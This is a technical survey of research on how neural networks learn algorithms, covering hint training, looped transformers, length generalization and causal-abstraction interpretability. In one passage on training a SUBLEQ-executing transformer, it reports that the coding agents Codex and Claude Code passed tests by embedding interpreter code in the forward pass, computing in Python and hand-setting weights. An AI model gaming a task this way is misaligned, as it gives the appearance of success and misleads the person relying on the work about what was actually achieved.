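A network trained on hints may not follow the algorithm's steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) tested this in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* by training the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort with 16 numbers. They applied the decoder for the final answer to the network's vectors after every step. For 32 of 64 lists, the decoder already produced a fully sorted list at step 4. Insertion sort itself finished at step 14 or 15, depending on whether the last number was already in place.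 The network's hint predictions remained poor throughout.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos show only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the number in the original benchmark, so longer training might have improved the hint predictions. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did find some sequential order in their network's hint predictions, but its output decoder did not follow that order. In both cases, the network could learn to predict the hints as a task separate from computing the answer. The hint loss only requires that a decoder can read the right state from the vectors. The same vectors can carry other information from step to step, and the final answer may depend on that information instead.

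### Rounding to exact states

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built a network that rounds the vector for each node and edge to one of a small, fixed set of states after every step, so it can't carry hidden information forward. Each attention head selects exactly one neighbor instead of averaging over all of them.

Numbers such as road lengths cannot be rounded this way without losing information, so the network stores them separately. Attention can find the neighbor with the smallest or largest number, and the states determine whether to keep a number, move it, add it to another or increase it by one. In Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, for example, the network has to learn when to add a road's length to a distance, but the addition itself is exact.

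The network was trained with hints on graphs of up to 16 nodes. It then made no errors on test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes for six problems, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and shortest paths. Without the rounding, it did no better than earlier networks.

A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, and there are finitely many combinations of the two. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked them all, along with the way attention selects neighbors. This guarantees that the trained network follows the algorithm on any graph, of any size, which testing on more graphs could not prove.

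Training without hints was less successful. On breadth-first search, no network reached a perfect score. The best ones apparently used their states to record each node's distance from the start, and failed when the distance exceeded the number of states.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the design to insertion sort. After training on lists of 16 numbers, their network sorted every test list of 128 and got every intermediate state right. But they had built in much of the algorithm. The network could move numbers only between neighboring positions, it received the result of every comparison, and they trained it on the correct intermediate states. They also had to train one component to predict whether the current number had reached its place. Without that training signal, the network sorted 0% of lists, even at length 16.

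A network can also learn its own discrete steps. The network in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) learns a set of instructions from inputs and outputs alone and generates a short program for each new task. When it was trained on tasks that shift a sequence by one to five places, its first programs for shifts of six to ten were always wrong. It did well on these shifts only after gradient descent revised the program to fit the task's examples.

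### A proof that training finds the rules

Experiments cannot guarantee that training will succeed, but Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* that it does so with high probability in a special setting. Their network has one layer of ReLU units. In the limit of infinitely many units, neural tangent kernel theory gives an exact formula for the network's average output on a new input after training. This output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on how similar the new input is to each training input.

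Each training example is a single rule, such as "if both digits are 1, write 0 and carry 1". Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, compared with more than a million possible pairs of numbers. The encoding gives every rule its own direction, so rules barely interfere. Rules that match the current input get a positive weight w₁, and all the others get a weight w₀ that is zero or slightly negative. An output bit that should be 1 comes out positive if

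w₁ + m·w₀ > 0

where m is the number of rules that don't match but would also set that bit. For addition, m is at most 1, and the condition holds for any m below 4. Rounding positive values to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the exact next state, which goes back into the network for the next step.

The random initial weights make each trained network deviate from the formula, so the proof averages many networks. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of digits. The same result covers multiplication and a one-instruction computer much like SUBLEQ.

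The theorem assumes someone has already split the algorithm into rules that don't overlap. The network learns something close to a table of these rules, and the loop and the rounding are supplied from outside. The memory size is also fixed, so adding longer numbers requires a new network. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to graph networks, in which all nodes share the same rules, and covers breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford.

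### Joining a reasoner to a language model

Graph networks need their input as a graph, but people usually describe problems in words. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the inputs and steps of the 30 algorithms into text, so that researchers can train and test language models on them.

*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues, 2024) used this text to test TransNAR, a model that combines a transformer with a graph network already trained on the algorithms. The transformer reads the problem as text and can attend to the graph network's node vectors. TransNAR did significantly better than a transformer alone, both on familiar problem sizes and on new ones. However, the graph network still needs the problem as a graph, and converting a problem stated in words into a graph is often the hard part.

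Later work has taken both approaches. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) combines a graph network with a language model to plan routes for several agents at once. *ORION* (2026) instead trains transformers directly on exact intermediate states, including those of eight CLRS algorithms in text form.

### A computer found by training

A network that learns one algorithm can run only that algorithm. A network that learned to execute any single SUBLEQ instruction could instead run every program that fits in its memory. Papailiopoulos helped construct suitable weights in 2023, and *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026) describes his attempt to find such weights by training.

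The training data are easy to make. An ordinary program generates a random machine state, executes one instruction and records the result. One of Papailiopoulos's students trained a transformer on such pairs for a couple of weeks without success. He later gave the problem to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and their first attempts failed too.

Both agents then took shortcuts. Codex put parts of the SUBLEQ interpreter into the forward pass as ordinary code, including the decision whether to jump. Claude Code replaced standard attention with another function and did the subtraction in Python. When Papailiopoulos objected, Claude Code built a proper four-layer transformer but set the weights by hand. The instructions allowed hand-set weights, but using them didn't answer his question.

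On the next attempt, he guided Claude Code more closely. Its earlier model had treated every number as one of about 65,000 tokens. He suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which reduced the vocabulary to 256. He thinks this was perhaps the most important reason training finally worked.

The resulting machine has 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. The cells and the program counter form a sequence of 33 tokens. The network is a standard transformer with six layers, eight heads per layer, a width of 256 and 4.9 million parameters. Each forward pass executes one instruction, and its output becomes the next input.

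An instruction changes at most two tokens, the program counter and one memory cell. A network that copied its input would therefore get about 94% of the tokens right without learning anything about SUBLEQ. To prevent this, the loss gave the changed tokens 100 times the weight of the others, which raised their share of the total weight from 6% to about 87%.

The trained network performed all of about 3,700 new single steps correctly. It also ran programs for multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers, although its training had included some individual steps from such programs but never a complete run. More than 99.5% of about 800 runs gave the correct result. The longest correct run computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps.

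Long runs require extremely reliable steps. If every step has the same chance of an error and any error spoils the result, the share of 60-step runs that succeed is (1 − error rate)⁶⁰:

| Error rate per step | Successful 60-step runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% |

Papailiopoulos had set 99% as the passing mark for every test, but a network that got 99% of single steps right would fail almost half of all 60-step runs. Even a network that got 3,700 steps right in a row could still have an error rate of about 0.08%, which would make it fail about one 60-step run in twenty. The complete runs are therefore better evidence than the single steps.

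Almost all the errors were copying errors. The network always computed the changed tokens correctly but occasionally failed to copy one of the roughly 30 values that should have stayed the same. A wider network did much better than a deeper, narrower one. Papailiopoulos suggests that width helps the network carry all the memory values at once, although the wider network also had twice as many parameters.

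It is unclear how far this method extends. Codex's first version passed the tests only with the help of the interpreter code. In its later attempt, with numbers up to about 8 million, it mostly failed at writing large values correctly. Its best network in that attempt fell short of the 99% mark, even though Codex had again written parts of the interpreter as code. Papailiopoulos thinks better guidance would have helped, but he didn't test this.

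Each pass of the successful network receives only the 33 tokens that the previous pass produced, and nothing else carries over between steps. An ordinary interpreter can check the state after every pass, so a correct run follows the SUBLEQ program step by step. The states don't show how the network executes an instruction within a pass. It might find the operands by matching addresses, as the hand-built machine does, or in some other way. It might calculate a difference digit by digit or have memorized the results for all 65,536 pairs of values. Training specified only the state after each instruction, which any of these methods would produce.

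## Which algorithm does training choose by itself?

The training data for the SUBLEQ network contained the correct machine state after every instruction, but most training data contain only inputs and correct answers, and several algorithms may produce the same answers. For example, to check whether a string has an odd number of ones, a network could flip a bit at every 1, or it could count the ones and check whether the total is odd. The two methods agree on the training data but can fail on different new inputs.

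### Shortcuts through an automaton

An automaton has a fixed set of states, reads one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state according to a table. A network could simulate it with one layer per symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied networks with far fewer layers than symbols. They call a solution a shortcut if it computes every state correctly and its depth grows more slowly than the input length.

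One of their automata tracks a walker in a corridor. In a corridor of four cells, a walker who starts in cell 1 and moves right four times, then left twice, visits cells 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Adding up all the moves gives 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, which is wrong because the wall blocked the fourth move. The shortcut finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds only the later moves to that position, which gives 4 − 2 = 2.

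A transformer can detect when the walker is at the right wall without tracking its position step by step. The running total of moves, ignoring the walls, is 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. Whenever this total climbs by three to a new peak, the walker must be at the right wall, wherever the climb began. Attention can compute all the running totals at once, so two layers are enough for any corridor length and any input length.

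Liu and colleagues prove that every automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth, which uses the same pairing as the parallel scan. Many automata also have a constant-depth shortcut, because they break down into counters and simple memory cells. Automata that compose arbitrary permutations of five objects have no constant-depth shortcut unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of 100 symbols. The labels gave the state at every position but no method for computing it. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new inputs of the same length, though training was unstable and many runs did worse. In one successful corridor network, some heads averaged over all earlier positions and others attended to the last contact with a wall, as the shortcut requires. Liu and colleagues don't claim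 that their trained networks match the constructions in general.

The networks were much less reliable on other kinds of input. On parity, accuracy fell when the share of ones moved away from the 50% used in training, and the errors depended on how many ones the input contained, as one would expect if the network adds up the ones and has learned which totals are odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer inputs. An LSTM, which has to process symbols in order, kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote out intermediate states and attended mainly to recent tokens.

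### Parity: weights that training misses

Suitable weights exist despite the failure on long inputs. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer that computes parity at any length. An extra token at position 0 collects the answer, so an input of n − 1 bits has n positions.

In the first layer, a head averages over all positions and returns k/n, where k is the number of ones. The MLP at position i then computes

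(1/n) · [ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1)]

This is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, so exactly one position is marked. For the input 1011, k is 3 and the mark is at position 3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. Subtracting the second head's result from the first's gives a positive number if the marked position is odd and a negative number if it is even.

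The network made no errors on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its margin shrinks quickly as strings get longer. For strings of even length n, the final score is at most 2/n² in size, or 0.000002 for n = 1,000. Layer normalization can enlarge this score as much as needed, but only without the small constant that software normally adds for numerical stability.

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings. None learned parity, nor did transformers with many other settings. This solution is hard to reach because it is sensitive to small errors in the weight that computes k/n. An error of 1% in that weight turns a count of 100 into 101, which moves the mark by one place and reverses the answer. The loss oscillates rapidly as the weight changes, so its slope gives gradient descent little guidance.

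Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this problem is not specific to one construction. They measure a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that would alter its output, averaged over all inputs. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity, because flipping any bit changes the output, but only about √n for a majority vote and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

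Flipping one input bit reverses the parity, but it changes the output of attention that averages over n positions by only about 1/n. The network has to amplify this difference through large weights or strong normalization, which also amplifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity, tiny random changes to its weights will ruin its predictions on sufficiently long inputs. Training would therefore have to find an exact solution, because an approximate one works only up to some length.

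They also trained each network on a single input length, from 4 to 30 bits. Some runs learned parity, but the solutions became more fragile as the length increased. Solutions for the majority and first-bit tasks were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. In the 25-bit parity runs, fragility jumped when the loss fell to zero. When the network output the parity after each bit, fragility stayed low even at a length of about 300, because each step then depends on only two bits.

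The theorem applies to very long inputs and transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the solutions, not the training process. It still explains why a network can learn parity at one length and fail to learn it at the next.

### Short programs and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposes a rule for predicting which tasks generalize to longer inputs. According to its conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize if three conditions hold:

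- One set of weights can solve the task at every length.
- A short program in RASP-L can express the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

RASP-L leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. A program can compare positions or move one place forward or back, but it can't divide a position by two or do other arithmetic with it.

The conjecture fits the results on seven tasks. Transformers generalized on four tasks that have short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a list with no repeated symbols. Copying such a list needs only an induction head, which finds the current symbol in the original list and returns the one after it. If symbols repeat, this method doesn't determine which occurrence to use. Transformers failed to generalize on copying with repeats, addition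 and parity. For addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs at least five tokens longer than any in training.

Changing the format of a task tests the conjecture more strongly, because it must predict the effect in advance. For parity, the researchers labeled the bits with letters and had the model write the label of each 1 followed by the parity so far. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with labels a to e, the model writes "even, c, odd, d, even". This version has a short program, and most networks trained on more than 35 bits solved inputs of 50 bits perfectly. Written steps can also lower accuracy. When the task was to find the most common symbol, this happened with a format that looked natural to people but needed a more complex program.

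The variety of the training data also mattered. Networks trained to count at a single length did not generalize at all. Networks that added numbers in the usual order failed on long carries until the training data included carries of every length.

One weakness of the original conjecture is that RASP-L was designed to contain what transformers learn easily. RASP-L also has no complete definition, so failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, the counting language from earlier, extended so that programs can also look back a fixed distance and use repeating patterns such as odd and even positions.

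An idealized learner provably generalizes to longer inputs if a C-RASP program for the task exists. The learner is given the correct output for every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among the transformers that match all these outputs, it picks one whose complexity score is close to the minimum. The score includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and attention based on position alone. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs up to length n. The proof works because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out.

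Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no such program. To process the second half of a 2N-symbol input, a C-RASP program needs only about log N bits of information from the first half, because it works mostly with counts. Copying an arbitrary string requires far more. Addition has no C-RASP program for a similar reason, and a separate proof rules out parity.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Their theory correctly separated successes from failures on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. Thirteen of the languages had programs, and the other four provably had none. One of those four only requires remembering whether the last symbol other than "e" was a "b", which is trivial for a recurrent network, but transformers failed to generalize on it. All these tasks are in TC⁰, so membership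 in that class doesn't predict which ones transformers generalize on. However, the researchers chose their training settings partly by accuracy on inputs of up to 100 symbols, which made success somewhat easier than it would have been without access to longer inputs.

The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know, but reports that no procedure can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. Bounds exist for fixed precision, but they can grow exponentially. The guarantee also assumes an idealized learner that fits its data perfectly, which gradient descent may not do. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large, randomly initialized transformer mixes many computations, so a short program could exist but be hard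 to find.

### Why loops help

Neither RASP-L nor an ordinary forward pass has loops. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, studied tasks solvable by repeating one short RASP-L program. For parity, each repetition shifts the input by one place and takes the exclusive or of the arriving bit and the answer so far. An input of n bits takes n repetitions. The repeated step is the same at every length, so once a network has learned it, a longer input only requires more repetitions.

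The training data contained no intermediate results, but each example came with the number of loops to run. The model had to give the right answer for a seven-bit input after seven loops and for an eight-bit input after eight. The same block therefore had to work for many loop counts, which favors a reusable step over a method tied to one depth.

After training on inputs of fewer than 20 bits, the looped network was almost perfect on inputs of more than 40 bits. It also handled addition and copying at lengths where ordinary transformers failed, even though they were as deep as the looped network was on its longest training inputs. A network that shared weights but always ran 20 loops also did worse, so sharing weights was not enough by itself. In the main tests, Fan and colleagues told the network how many loops to run. Stopping at the loop with the most confident output also worked well,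 at least when they measured confidence over a whole batch of inputs.

### A solved prefix that grows with every loop

A correct answer after n loops doesn't show that each loop performs one step. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in about 170 small looped networks. Most of them learned to combine lists of elements from a mathematical group, such as permutations, and to give the running result at every position. Permutations can be combined serially or with a parallel scan, so the task can be used to test which method training produces.

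In networks that learned the task, the correct answers spread from left to right. After each loop, the solved part of the list was longer by a nearly constant number of positions v. This speed depended on how many loops the network had in training:

v ≈ training length / number of loops

| Loops for a list of n | Required speed | Measured, S₄ | Measured, A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
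| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

S₄ contains the 24 permutations of four objects, and A₅ contains the 60 even permutations of five. Training generally produced a speed just high enough to finish in time. Parity was an exception, since its speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5, however many loops were available. Zhang and colleagues haven't shown that faster solutions were equally easy to train, so the pattern doesn't prove that training prefers the slowest solution.

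A network's speed predicts how much of a list it gets right when it has too few loops to finish. On lists of 32 permutations, networks with a speed of 1 got 26% of positions right after 8 loops, 51% after 16, 78% after 24 and 99% after 32. Running more loops than in training can therefore correct the later positions in a list, but running too many can reduce accuracy. The accuracy of networks trained with roughly log₂ n loops rose from 69% after 8 loops to 97% after 16, then fell to 78% after 48.

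A parallel scan would need only about log₂ n loops, but networks trained with about that many worked through the list serially, at a speed of about 2. On a public parity benchmark, they therefore failed completely at 64 bits after training on 32. With one loop per bit, two of four runs solved 128-bit inputs almost perfectly, but none solved 256-bit inputs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights favors the serial method, while ordinary transformers learn parallel scans. The first claim has good support, because their looped networks kept using the serial method even when given position encodings that a scan could use. For the second, they rely on Liu and colleagues, whose transformers had at most 16 layers for 100 symbols. Those transformers couldn't have processed just one symbol per layer, but nobody showed that they used a scan.

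A direct comparison of separate and shared weights in 12-layer networks gave mixed results. With the same total number of weights, separate weights in every layer gave 15% accuracy on lists of 64 elements from S₄, full sharing gave 21%, and partial sharing gave up to 28%. When the networks had equal width instead, separate weights did slightly better than full sharing. Accuracy alone doesn't show which algorithm the networks with separate weights used.

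### A₅, S₅ and the order of lessons

S₅ contains all 120 permutations of five objects. Composing lists from A₅ and from S₅ is equally hard in terms of circuit classes, but training treated them very differently. With as many loops as positions, 8 of 22 runs learned A₅, and the rest never got past the second position. No run learned S₅ with the standard curriculum, which moves from short lists to longer ones. (Neither result conflicts with the limits on constant depth, because the number of loops grows with the list.)

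S₅ was already difficult to learn with only two permutations. A network has to learn 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations for S₅, compared with 60 × 60 = 3,600 for A₅. The smallest network learned the A₅ pairs in about 4,000 training steps but hadn't learned the S₅ pairs after 40,000. A wider network learned the S₅ pairs in 6,500 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the wider network only on pairs for 20,000 steps before introducing longer lists. All ten runs learned S₅, and each got at least 92% of lists completely right at twice the training length. The stall was apparently caused by learning the combinations and the chaining at the same time.

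Once a network had learned the serial method, it could adapt to a new number of loops. Four A₅ networks trained first with n loops and then with about log₂ n. All four kept the serial method, and their speed rose from 1 to 2. Forcing the serial order by presenting the input one element per loop was less successful, as networks learned parity but neither A₅ nor S₅.

### Measuring when an answer settles

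Researchers often compare a network's loops with one another or skip a loop to see whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues show that these tests can't distinguish algorithms once the network has reached a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. For example, Newton's method and gradient descent take different steps to reach 1/4, but both then stay there, so their last steps look identical and skipping one doesn't change the answer.

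The same happened in 64 networks that were perfectly accurate at their training lengths but scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on longer inputs. In every network with enough solved examples to test, skipping a single loop changed none of the correct answers. The similarity between a network's loops had little relation to how well it generalized.

Their alternative is to measure how many loops the answer takes to settle. The convergence time τ(n, i) is the first loop from which the decoded answer at position i no longer changes, in an input of length n. The largest τ(n, i) over all positions shows how the number of useful loops grows with n. This maximum stays flat for a constant-depth shortcut, grows with log n for a parallel scan, and grows with n for a serial method. In a control network that received one bit per loop and so had to work serially, it rose by exactly one loop per bit.

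Zhang and colleagues also used activation patching, because a settled answer doesn't show what caused it. They replaced the state at one position and loop, then ran the remaining loops. This never damaged earlier positions. Later positions that the network had already solved were unaffected, but unsolved ones went wrong. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved at the measured speed. The serial order is therefore part of how these networks compute the answer.

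### The same block, different work

A network that advances at a steady average speed may not do the same thing in every loop. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped networks to find the node eight steps along a path in a graph, grading only the final answer. When they decoded the networks' predictions after each loop, some walks advanced mostly one node per loop and others mostly two, even in the same network. After reaching the target, the predictions stayed there.

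The weights are the same in every loop, so any difference between loops must come from the state that enters the block. To test this, Wu and colleagues froze a trained network and inserted a small linear map before one additional loop. The map changes each position separately, so it can't follow the graph itself. With one map, the loop advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. With a different map, it advanced two nodes in 98.2% of cases.

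Much of this effect passes through attention. Copying only the attention weights from a run with the one-step map into a run without it raised average accuracy across three networks from 39.2% to 61.6%. In Ouro, after light fine-tuning on a task about people passing on a letter, copying the attention weights of 16 heads raised the score from 0 to 248 out of 256, compared with 251 for the map itself.

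The control is limited, since accuracy fell to 56.3% when the one-step map acted three times in a row. But the results show that one block can hold more than one operation and that its input can determine which one it performs. The permutation networks may progress more steadily partly because training graded their answer at every position.

### Is the simplest algorithm the one that wins?

A common explanation is that training finds the simplest algorithm that fits the data. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives this idea a precise form for looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes a function. As K grows, the smallest weights θ that compute the function satisfy

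‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K

The left side measures the weights' total size. Since weight decay penalizes large weights, the best possible solution under the right penalty is close to the shortest program that fits the data.

This agrees with the success of loops on parity, where a short repeated step works at every length. But we can't infer from it what an ordinary transformer will learn, because a program that is short with loops may be long or impossible without them. In the ALTA experiments, the step-by-step parity program had fewer rules than the program that counts the 1s, but trained transformers behaved like the counting program. The original, unrestricted RASP also has a simple program for parity at all lengths, which is why the conjecture needed a narrower language.

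Musat's theorem also describes only the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never reach. All 22 runs on A₅ used the same task and architecture, but only eight learned the task. On S₅, runs consistently failed until training started with pairs, and then all ten succeeded, although the function and its shortest program were the same as before.

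## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

Many algorithms compute the same function, so correct outputs alone can't show which one a network runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, all between 1 and 10, contains each number exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, 10. Another looks for duplicates, since ten numbers in this range with no repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms of these two kinds in RASP and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, whichever method they used.

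### Outputs, probes and interventions

Matching outputs are the weakest evidence that a network implements an algorithm, though a mismatch can rule one out. Intermediate values that a probe can read are stronger evidence, but the network may not use them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network that adds three digits a, b and c. Its three hidden units hold a + b, a + b + c, and c, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can read a + b perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit does not affect the output.

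Activation patching gives the strongest evidence that a network implements an algorithm, provided the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, an algorithm might add a and b, store the sum, and then add c. For the input (1, 2, 3), it stores 3 and returns 6. For (4, 5, 6), it stores 9 and returns 15. Replacing the stored 3 with 9 in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a network runs this algorithm and keeps a + b at some location, then copying that location's activation from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should also give 12. The theory of causal abstraction calls such a patch an interchange intervention.

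In the network with the unused sum, the patch changes the hidden units from (3, 6, 3) to (9, 6, 3), but the output stays at 6. The network therefore fails the intervention test, even though the probe succeeds. A network with one unit for a + b, another for c, and an output that adds them would return 12 and pass.

A single match isn't enough, because the result would also be 12 (1 + 11) if the patched unit held b + c. Patching from (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, since b + c now predicts 15 while the original hypothesis still predicts 12. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs, or a million ordered pairs for three digits. The location that holds c has to pass the same test.

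Causal abstraction generalizes this example. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own part of the network, and a function τ translates the activations there into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after intervention ω(i)

for every permitted intervention i, where ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Parts of the network can remain unassigned. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines interventions whose patched values come from runs that were themselves patched.

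Real networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied such tests to two networks that classified whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the answers right and partly matched an algorithm that combines the relations between words and phrases step by step. An LSTM got 46% right and showed no such structure.

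### Alignment maps

A network may also spread one variable over several units. Suppose an adding network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 2(a + b) − c
h₂ = (a + b) + 2c

and returns 0.2h₁ + 0.6h₂, which always equals a + b + c. For (1, 2, 3) the units are (3, 9), and for (4, 5, 6) they are (12, 21). Copying only the first unit from the second run into the first gives 7.8, and copying only the second gives 13.2. Neither is the 12 that the algorithm predicts.

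However, (2h₁ + h₂)/5 equals a + b, and (2h₂ − h₁)/5 equals c. In these coordinates, we can change a + b from 3 to 9 and leave c at 3. Converting back gives h₁ = h₂ = 15, and the output is 12.

An alignment map is a reversible change of coordinates for a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. Training adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, so that patched runs give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The researcher then tests the map on new pairs of inputs. The original method allows only rotations.

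*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both were "same" or both were "different". The natural algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two judgments. Earlier work had found no sets of individual units that matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal them.

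The search trains the map to produce the same behavior that researchers then treat as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A sufficiently flexible map might therefore produce a match even if the network contributes little to it.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this happens if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network, under five assumptions:

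- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a unique activation, a complicated enough map can in effect look up which inputs a patched state came from, then convert that state into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output.

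Sutter and colleagues tested how easily they could find such maps by training reversible neural networks to serve as them. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in earlier layers, but nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. The nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

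The results were similar when the task was to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights, which can't do the task and so can't be using this algorithm to do it.

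Training may be unable to find a perfect map even if one exists. One candidate algorithm for the task with two pairs stores the first object, and no map matched it in more than about half of the patched runs. Some of the maps that training did find had low interchange-intervention accuracy when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

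More than one explanation can pass even without nonlinear maps. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive or (XOR).

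They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. For each part, they labeled its units as logic gates in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 536 labelings per part and 45,543 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's variables. They found 159 placements of these variables with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

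The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The decline leveled off at about four gates.

These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because an algorithm found in two places is counted twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a unit's activations can rule out few labels. A richer task would rule out more. But the problem can still occur in larger networks trained on realistic data. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 subnetworks of the last few layers that each reproduced those layers'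 output.

They doubt that choosing the smallest explanation would solve this, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to give a causal reason for leaving out any part. Another option is to accept several explanations if each predicts and controls the network well. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if the aim is control, but it doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses.

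Sun and Toneva address a more limited question with a test of whether two networks share an algorithm, which doesn't require identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behavior. If the two networks share an algorithm, one network's activations should resemble those of the other's variants about as closely as those of its own variants. On the permutation task, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

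### Disconnected and dormant directions

A rotation can also give a misleading match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

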